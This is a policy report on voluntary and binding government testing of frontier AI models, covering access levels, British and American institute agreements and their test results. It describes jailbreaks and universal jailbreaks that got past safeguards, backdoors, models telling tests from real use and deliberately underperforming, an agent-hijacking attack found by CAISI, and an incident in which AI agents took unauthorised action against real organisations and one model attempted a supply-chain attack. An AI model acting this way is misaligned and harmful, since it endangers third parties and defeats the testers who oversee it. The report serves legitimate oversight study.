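# Voluntary and binding government access to frontier AI models, and the worry about too many national safety institutes

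## What governments ask for, and what makes access voluntary or binding

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A small number of companies build such models, and since 2023 governments have asked them to let officials test the models, often before public release. Before then, companies mostly just briefed officials on the risks, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). This changed in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where companies committed to independent testing of their newest models and the British government launched a body to do some of it.

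That body was the first AI safety institute, a government organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. In most countries, such an institute has no power to regulate. Other institutes followed quickly, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a think-tank commentary of August 2026, lists fourteen jurisdictions that have one. The British institute (UK AISI below) opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of the Commerce Department. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, which gives it legal powers that the British and American institutes lack.

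### Why a state wants its own tests

Companies test their own models at length and also bring in private evaluators, so a government could in principle just read the results. One argument against this is that developers need an outside check. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) observe in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that pace and commercial pressure can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. However, private evaluators can also provide an outside check.

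Private evaluators usually lack secret knowledge. Judging whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is any good requires knowing how such weapons work, which a company's staff mostly do not know and are not allowed to know. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives roughly this reason in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* for working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Together they also built a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, which distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling to the areas where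 governments know more. Because governments cannot easily share their secrets with the company, the people who hold them need some way to access the model. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, CAISI's current agreements allow this by supporting testing in classified environments and letting evaluators from several agencies take part.

The argument is strong for nuclear weapons and some kinds of cyberattack, but much weaker elsewhere. Nobody needs a security clearance to test whether a model deceives its users, and CEPA notes that private specialists such as Apollo Research already do that work. CEPA adds that governments outside the United States have another motive, which is to avoid relying on the companies' own claims or on American assessments they may never get to read.

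### Information, and the model itself

A government can ask a developer for information about a model or for access to try it, and the developer can grant either without the other. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, which answered British government questions in nine safety areas, including model security and vulnerability reporting. Answering them did not require giving officials access to a model.

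*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the information a company can be asked for. It sorts this information into four groups: training data, the settings in which the company deploys the model, internal test results, and safety measures. In each group a company can disclose a little or a lot. For internal tests, the smallest disclosure is an assertion about the results. OpenAI, for example, gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A company can disclose more by describing its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the most by handing over complete reports with transcripts. Similarly, a company can list the kinds of incident it tracks without describing any actual incidents.

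An attestation without supporting evidence is only as reliable as the company that makes it. Detailed documents are much more useful, partly because testers can use them to decide where to look. Anthropic gave American and British government testers the design of its safeguards, its list of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules, so that they would not be "searching blindly for weaknesses". These documents would also help an attacker who obtained them, and details of how a company selects its training data would help a competitor.

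Still, documents are no substitute for the model itself. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Testers who can only query the model may well miss it, even if they have the entire training set.

### The depths of access to a model

The shallowest form of access is the public interface, which any customer can use after release. Testing through it adds almost no risk for the company. A tester can see how well the safeguards work in practice, but the safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and query limits may leave too few responses for reliable statistics. Any dangerous capability the tester finds is also already available to the public.

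The next level of access is API access before release. An API is an interface through which outsiders send the model prompts and read its answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. At this stage, testers can find dangerous abilities or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) while the company still has time to act. The access exposes the company to modest risks. Someone who can send enough queries can train an imitation on the answers, a technique known as distillation, and someone who steals a password can use the model without permission. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through queries as medium, and the risk that query access helps someone bypass the safeguards as high. They call these ratings indicative and based them on workshops that Google supported. The ratings were made for private evaluators, so they apply to governments only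 by analogy.

A model that gives no useful answer to a question about nerve agents may lack the knowledge or may be refusing to share it. To find out which, testers need a version with the safeguards removed, which developers often call "helpful-only". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) considers how release decisions depend on both a model's dangerous abilities and its refusals. A model that has no dangerous abilities but refuses poorly can probably be released, with a warning that its successors will need better safeguards. One that has dangerous abilities and refuses reliably may be fit for release behind an API, but publishing its weights would be reckless because users could remove the refusals. If a model has dangerous abilities and also complies, the company has to strengthen its safeguards before any release.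 Testers need results from both versions to tell these cases apart. Every such result is only a lower bound on the danger, since a more skilful tester might have got more out of the same model.

Lending out a model without safeguards is dangerous for the company, because a malicious tester could use it to carry out the attack being studied and a careless one could leak its outputs. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that government bodies and private evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on. That has since changed, at least in part. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given both institutes completely unprotected versions, and by May 2026 CAISI had reported that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or no safeguards.

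Beyond a model's answers, governments can ask to see its reasoning and the company's logs. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a tester who reads the raw version can sometimes see whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. This has become more pressing. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Logs of the company's own tests help with the same problem, and live scores from its safety filters show an attacker's progress from one attempt to the next.

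Testers may also ask for log-probabilities, the numbers behind the model's choice of each next word or word-fragment (a token). Their use is easiest to see with a rare answer. If a model gives some harmful reply once in ten thousand tries, a tester who samples a thousand replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities in hand the tester can compute how likely that particular reply is, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

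$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt and y the reply. (A harmful answer has many possible wordings, so this reduces the need for sampling and does not end it.) The cost to the company is that the same numbers give away trade secrets. Researchers have used them to work out the internal dimensions of commercial models.

The deepest level of access is to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. Testers who can work directly on the weights can watch the model's internal states, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and find behaviour that questioning would not reveal. But the company could permanently lose control of the model if the weights leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing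 network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high wherever outsiders can read a model's internals, and they consider the ability to change those internals the riskiest form of access.

Testers can work on the weights without taking a copy away, though, either through a special interface or on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues think this makes the risk manageable, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such full access on a closed commercial model.

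Their paper groups these depths into three access levels. "Black-box" testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, "grey-box" testers see some of its internals, and "white-box" testers see all of them. They match each level to a standard in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. This match is their own interpretation, and the Code allows others.

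| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, versions without safeguards, chain of thought | System prompt, topics in the training data, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2, grey-box | Also log-probabilities, filter responses, retraining on the tester's own data | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
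| AL3, white-box | Also full internal states and custom retraining | Also make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The vocabulary has not settled. Hurel and colleagues borrow the same three levels but move the raw chain of thought up to the second.

The length of access limits what testers can do. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but they can rarely build new tests or repeat the ones that failed. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

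### From a promise to a licence

Access is voluntary if a company can legally refuse or end it, and binding if a government can require it and punish refusal. Several kinds of arrangement fall between the loosest and the tightest.

A public promise is the loosest kind of access commitment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the Bletchley summit to give UK AISI access to their latest models before release. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists UK AISI and CAISI among the outside bodies that have tested its models. A promise can leave unspecified which models it covers and how much access it gives, and a company that breaks it risks only its reputation.

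A memorandum of understanding, or a similar negotiated agreement, sets out what the testers receive, who sees the results, and how both parties protect secrets. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced agreements of this kind with three developers in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Such agreements make cooperation routine, but either side can still let them lapse. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that UK AISI had not received one model that American testers had.

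A government can also make something a company wants conditional on access. It might buy only from developers that submit to testing, or protect them from certain lawsuits. A company can still legally refuse, but it gives up the benefit. How voluntary this is depends on how large the benefit is and whether the company can do without it. People can reasonably disagree about when a strong incentive becomes compulsion.

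Access stops being voluntary when the law requires companies to answer requests. A regulator may then demand documents or the model, and a company that refuses faces a penalty. Licensing goes furthest, because a company may not release a model until a government approves it. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write some practices into law.

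A legal obligation does not by itself give governments deeper access to models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but Bowen and colleagues note that it did not explicitly require test results for models both with and without their safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, provided models without safeguards under voluntary agreements.

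### Access and the power to block

A right to test a model is also separate from a right to stop its release. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described its work as that of an evaluator and "not a regulator". It does not certify any system as safe, and it takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release one. Its findings can still lead to changes in a model before release. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities relevant to biological weapons before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and that all of them were fixed before the launch. The case is harder when a problem has no quick fix, because an institute without the power to block a release can only advise delay.

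A binding right of access does not necessarily give a government the power to block a release. A law could require a company to submit every model for testing but still let the company choose the release date.

A statute could also let a minister order a model off the market after a serious incident, based only on the company's reports, without giving any official the right to test models. A licensing authority could likewise decide on paperwork alone, although in practice it would find it easy to obtain a model for testing because the applicant needs its approval.

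A guaranteed testing period somewhat blurs the distinction between access and the power to block a release. If a law guaranteed testers 20 business days with the finished model before its release, it would delay the model by about four weeks, even though no official could block the release.

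## The British agreement of 2023 and how far it was kept

Britain has been asking AI companies for early access to their models for longer than any other country. It was also the first to reach an access agreement with the leading developers, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). It is hard to judge whether the companies kept the agreement, because the government's public statements from 2023 each describe it differently and none sets out its terms.

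### May and June 2023

On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. TIME reports that he got each of them to agree to give his government access to their latest models before release. A task force of officials he had set up a month earlier would test the models for dangers. In the joint statement that followed, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the three executives agree to "work closely with" the task force, which had initial funding of £100 million. The statement does not mention access to models.

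On 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". "Early" suggests access before release, but a company could give "priority" access to a model that was already on sale. Sunak did not say which models, how long officials would have them, or whether officials would get more than customers get. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

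TIME reports that officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant.

### The negotiation over weights and logs

The government first asked developers to hand over their model weights, the deepest form of access. With the weights on secure government computers, officials could have examined the models' internals and asked them about nuclear secrets or bioweapons without the developers seeing the questions.

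The companies refused to give the government their model weights. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also worried that giving the weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. The government soon concluded that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface, and it dropped the request. Officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

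Testing on the companies' own computers created a different problem, because company staff could watch. Some researchers feared that a company that knew the tests could adjust its model to pass them by hiding unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

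This last condition matters because secret knowledge is one of the main reasons for a government to do its own testing. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that his staff work around it by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. They reason that a model able to give detailed experimental advice about the first could do the same for the second. The method seems sound for testing general laboratory skill, but it is less suited to finding out whether a model knows a particular secret fact, since the substitute question leaves that fact out.

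The compromise also depended on trust, because officials had no obvious way to confirm that a company was keeping no logs, and the companies gave up records they would normally use to spot misuse. In early 2025 the institute lacked the staff, equipment and access to study model weights, and Irving thought some experiments could only take place inside the companies. If that changed, he said, "We will ask again, more intensely".

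### The statement at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit in November 2023 produced the only text on testing that governments and companies endorsed together. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part in the session. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that testing of frontier AI models "should be conducted before and after" they are deployed. The participants did not require any company to hand over a model, and they set no timetable or level of access.

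The text also gave each government the role of ensuring that models "developed within their countries" were tested by outsiders. Most of the leading models came from American companies, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American group. Read literally, the text therefore gave the main role to the American government, although it encouraged governments to work together and share results. It also kept governments responsible for protecting their citizens from models built elsewhere, which gave Britain some basis for doing its own tests.

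Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described the outcome in much stronger terms, calling it a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published the same day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others praised the new institute and looked forward to working with it, but none of them promised it access to a model.

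The Ada Lovelace Institute nonetheless treated pre-release access as a commitment by four companies, and TIME's account of the May meeting suggests that the executives did promise something in private. The most likely explanation is an oral promise without detailed terms. A company that later withheld a model would be going against what the Prime Minister had told the public without breaking a specific clause.

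### The dispute of April 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not given the institute the access Sunak had announced. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and Nick Clegg of Meta objected to having to satisfy each jurisdiction separately.

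Some commentators disputed the report by asking what commitment the companies had broken, since nobody could produce one in writing. Others had heard privately from people at the institute and at one of the developers that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models, but that nobody could say more because of secrecy about those models.

The second objection is hearsay, and later evidence mostly fits Politico's account. The institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, so it had access to at least one model by then. TIME later reported that the institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch. The other two pre-launch tests that TIME names, of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came after Politico's article. In late August, Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024) reported that Anthropic was already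 sharing some models with the British institute. Other early tests may have remained secret.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May 2024 that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access that Britain's AI Safety Institute had requested. It based this on "recent reporting", so its statement does not independently confirm Politico's account.

The objection about the missing commitment is stronger, but it doesn't help the companies much. They had stood beside Sunak while he claimed an agreement on testing before release, and they could have spoken up if they thought he was overstating it.

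### The record of tests

In *Our First Year*, Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, reported in November 2024 that the institute had evaluated 16 models. This figure is weak evidence of whether the companies kept the 2023 promise, because the institute also tests models that are already public, which requires no special permission. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the first results it published, in May 2024, came from five publicly available models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute identified them only by colours such as red and purple. TIME could establish that the institute had tested at least three of the 16 models before launch.

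The clearest lapse came in 2025 and involved Google, the first company to cooperate. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and later said it had shared the model with the institute only after that date. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The activist group PauseAI published the letter, whose signatories included former defence secretary Des Browne.

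The lawmakers cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, rather than the promises of 2023. They complained that Google had released the model without key safety information. Under the Seoul commitments, companies would publicly report their models' capabilities and risks and disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. As Fortune describes the disclosure commitment, a company could meet it by truthfully saying that no government had tested its model. So Google may have broken its Seoul commitment on reporting, but withholding the model from government testers until after release went against only the looser understanding of 2023.

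In September, Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rules required developers to share their models. The institute's relationship with Google nevertheless recovered. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider research partnership with the institute, which includes access to the company's proprietary models and data. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), who had become the institute's director that year, also described closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, under memoranda that commit each company to work with the institute. He put the number of models tested at more than 30.

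The institute has since published findings on many more models by name. The table lists the tests most relevant to access, based on TIME's reporting and the AI Security Institute's blog.

| Model | Timing | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Before launch | No significant unknown risks, according to two people who spoke to TIME |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (Anthropic) | Before launch, with the American institute | Joint report, November 2024 |
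| o1 (OpenAI) | Before launch, with the American institute | Joint report, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | After release | Google's acknowledgement of the timing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Before release, on an early version | Tests for misaligned behaviour, November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | While Anthropic was withholding it from general release | Large gains in simulated cyberattacks with many steps, spring 2026 |
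| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Findings published in spring 2026 | Second model to complete one of those simulated attacks from start to finish |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | Findings published in July 2026, with CAISI | Weaker at cyber tasks than the leading American closed models |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Findings published in September 2026 | More frequent unauthorised attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |

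The test of Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence that the voluntary arrangement can work. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release, and CEPA reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States given access to assess it. Within a week, the institute published a warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. But Anthropic declined to submit a later model, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September.

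The institute also had a serious accident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its evaluations, and in October published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software it relies on). Before lending out a dangerous model, companies can now fairly ask whether the government can contain it.

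### What the tests changed

The institute often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon would help others make one. But the secrecy also usually prevents outsiders from comparing what the institute found with what the company did next.

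In late 2025, the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public analysis of trends across its two years of testing. The selected, combined results in the report show how fast capabilities are growing, but not how any company responded to a particular finding.

The strongest evidence of an effect concerns safeguards. Beaumont wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. The repairs to GPT-5 before its launch are another example. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute probably deserves some credit for the improvement,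 but its share is impossible to measure because the companies were also doing their own work on safeguards and using other outside testers.

There is less sign that the tests have affected companies' decisions to release models. In November 2024 the British and American institutes found that testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released. Neither Ilott and Leung in 2024 nor Beaumont in 2025 claimed that a finding had delayed a launch, although their reviews were a chance to list achievements.

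The tests have also been useful regardless of how the companies responded. Ilott and Leung wrote that evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". Beaumont added that the institute had run exercises and briefings with national security bodies to prepare for new capabilities. A government that learns early what a model can do can warn hospitals or power companies even if it has no say over the release, but only if it receives the important models.

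### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in May 2024 that the arrangement was failing and that the central problem was the lack of legal powers. It compared the AI Safety Institute's position to testing new drugs by the manufacturer's standards, with no power to refuse approval. It concluded that testing "is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

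It also objected that even companies that granted access usually let the institute only send prompts through an API, so its testers could not examine the training data. It added that small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to the version released to the public. The risks, it argued, also depend on the product built from a model and on the people who use it, and a laboratory test captures neither. A later study by the same organisation similarly concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish safety alone, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

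The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to let the British institute and other regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block unsafe releases. Britain could make compliance a condition of selling to a market of nearly 70 million people. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that a levy on the industry might have to pay part of the cost.

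Eight months later Irving told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," though he was describing the institute's general approach and not answering this criticism directly. Officials had likewise concluded from the argument over weights that without the companies' goodwill they would have nothing to test. Beaumont later gave a different reason for the companies' cooperation, saying that the tests were rigorous and reproducible and that companies learned something from them.

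Later events partly support both sides. The institute went from three known pre-launch tests to being among the first outsiders to examine Mythos Preview, which a hostile relationship is unlikely to have produced. The repairs to safeguards also show that testing can be meaningful without approval powers, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's conclusion goes too far. But relying on goodwill let the companies choose which models were tested, and Google used that choice with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Irving partly conceded this when he told TIME that a wholly voluntary system leaves the institute little option but to stay on good terms with the companies.

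Several of the Ada Lovelace Institute's other objections would remain if the law changed. A statute could give testers the training data and the final version of a model, but a laboratory test would still not predict how millions of people will use a product.

### Why Britain has not legislated

Sunak's Conservative government favoured light regulation. The Labour Party, which defeated it in summer 2024, had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the institute wanted to work with more companies and that the promised legislation would make this easier.

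Parliament could establish the institute in law without giving it a right of access to models. This would make the institute harder for a later government to abolish, but any company could still refuse it a model. The public descriptions of the plan did not specify how far the new powers would go.

The government did not introduce the bill. In 2025 Computing's *IT Essentials* cited a Guardian report in which a Labour source described it as "properly in the background". By then the government had shifted its priorities towards investment and economic growth. In February 2025, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the closing declaration at the Paris AI summit, and the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".

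Part of the explanation is economic. TIME valued Britain's AI economy at £5.8 billion in 2023 and observed that ministers had reason not to antagonise companies that could expand it or take much of it elsewhere. Britain also has little jurisdiction over firms whose models and staff are mostly in the United States. It could threaten to close its market, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed, but closing it would cut British businesses off from the models.

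The voluntary arrangement has weakened the case for a law. In late 2025 Sunak, by then out of office, told Olson that "The right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies such as OpenAI were working well with the testers in London (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). Hersey saw the companies' support for voluntary testing as part of an effort to hold off strict British and American rules. A law would eventually end the institute's dependence on the companies' goodwill, but companies that opposed the bill could stop cooperating before it took effect.

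In late 2026 Britain still had no law requiring companies to give the institute access to their models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights. The committee cannot oblige ministers to introduce a bill. Its proposal also covers far more than testing frontier models, so a government that accepted it would still have to decide whether to make access compulsory.

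## The American testing agreements, 2024 to May 2026

The United States began asking for early access later than Britain did, but put its arrangements in writing. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these were the first agreements of their kind between the American government and the industry.

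### What the memoranda covered

Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. Access after release lets testers continue with the developer's help, which ordinary customers don't have, once the rush before a launch is over. The memoranda also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

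Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. In its announcement, NIST did not define a "major" model, say how long before release the testers would get one, or mention versions without safeguards. It also did not announce any promise by the companies to wait for the results, or by the institute to publish them. Still, the two companies had now agreed to a text, and nobody could show one for the British promises of 2023.

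### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first public product of the agreements was a joint American and British test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model. The models covered in the technical reports are long out of date, but the reports remain a detailed public account of how such tests are run.

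Anthropic gave both institutes access to a pre-release version for a limited period. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe what their staff did with it:

1. They ran trial versions of the tests on a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was.
2. They corrected the prompts and the test environments.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
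4. They reviewed the results, fixed a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it used software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with reasoning and a proposed action. The program turned that action into a command, ran it on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

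Each institute ran its own tests in four areas: biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. The institutes compared the model with three others already public. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release on 22 October. The results became public four weeks later, on 19 November.

The joint test of OpenAI's o1, which came out in December, followed nearly the same steps but did not cover safeguards. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and from the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

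| Model tested | Test | Institute | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 public hacking challenges | American | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | British | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | American | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software engineering | British | 66% | 64% |
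| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General reasoning | British | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | 40 public hacking challenges | American | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Hacking challenges at "technical non-expert" level | British | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | British | 46% | 46% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. On 40 tasks that a model either solves or fails, a score p has a standard error of

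$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{40}}$$

which is about 7 percentage points for Sonnet's score and 8 for o1's. Sonnet solved 13 of the American challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, so they were effectively level. o1 solved 18, which suggests a real lead without proving one. The o1 scores also count a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. On a single attempt o1 averaged 35%. For judging danger the higher figure is often the better one, because an attacker who can tell whether an attack has worked can simply try again.

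The biology results show how much a model's score can depend on the testers' skill. Sonnet scored well below human experts in most categories of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. When the American testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute also tested Sonnet's biological abilities but did not publish the results.

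The testers acknowledged that they had little time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might get more out of the model. They tested an early version of o1 that handled tools badly and lacked some of the protections planned for release. They built workarounds and reran all the tests, but warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. In both reports, they warned against reading the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release.

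The American testers got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using public jailbreaks. Anthropic knew both institutes' initial findings before the launch, but the institutes' public summary does not mention any change Anthropic made in response, so it is unclear what the feedback achieved.

### Testers from other agencies

Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and advised on how realistic the tasks were. The institute had just made this kind of help routine by setting up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the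 Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

Through TRAINS, staff at the national laboratories and the National Security Agency, who have classified knowledge that a standards agency lacks, can help design tests and attack the models. Their agencies don't each have to negotiate access with every company, and the companies have one main point of contact in Washington.

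### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), her departure left the institute's direction open. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

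The tasks he gave CAISI changed less than this language suggests. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangerous abilities. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the fact that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name.

The Commerce Department did change some of CAISI's priorities. It told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and hostile influence, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The body that had tested models with the British institute was now also supposed to protect American companies from foreign rules. These roles are compatible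 as long as the foreign partner has no power to regulate, which is true of the British institute but not of the EU's AI Office.

The technical work continued after the change of name, and the best evidence of its value comes from that period. In July 2025 OpenAI asked CAISI to help look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. Its team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

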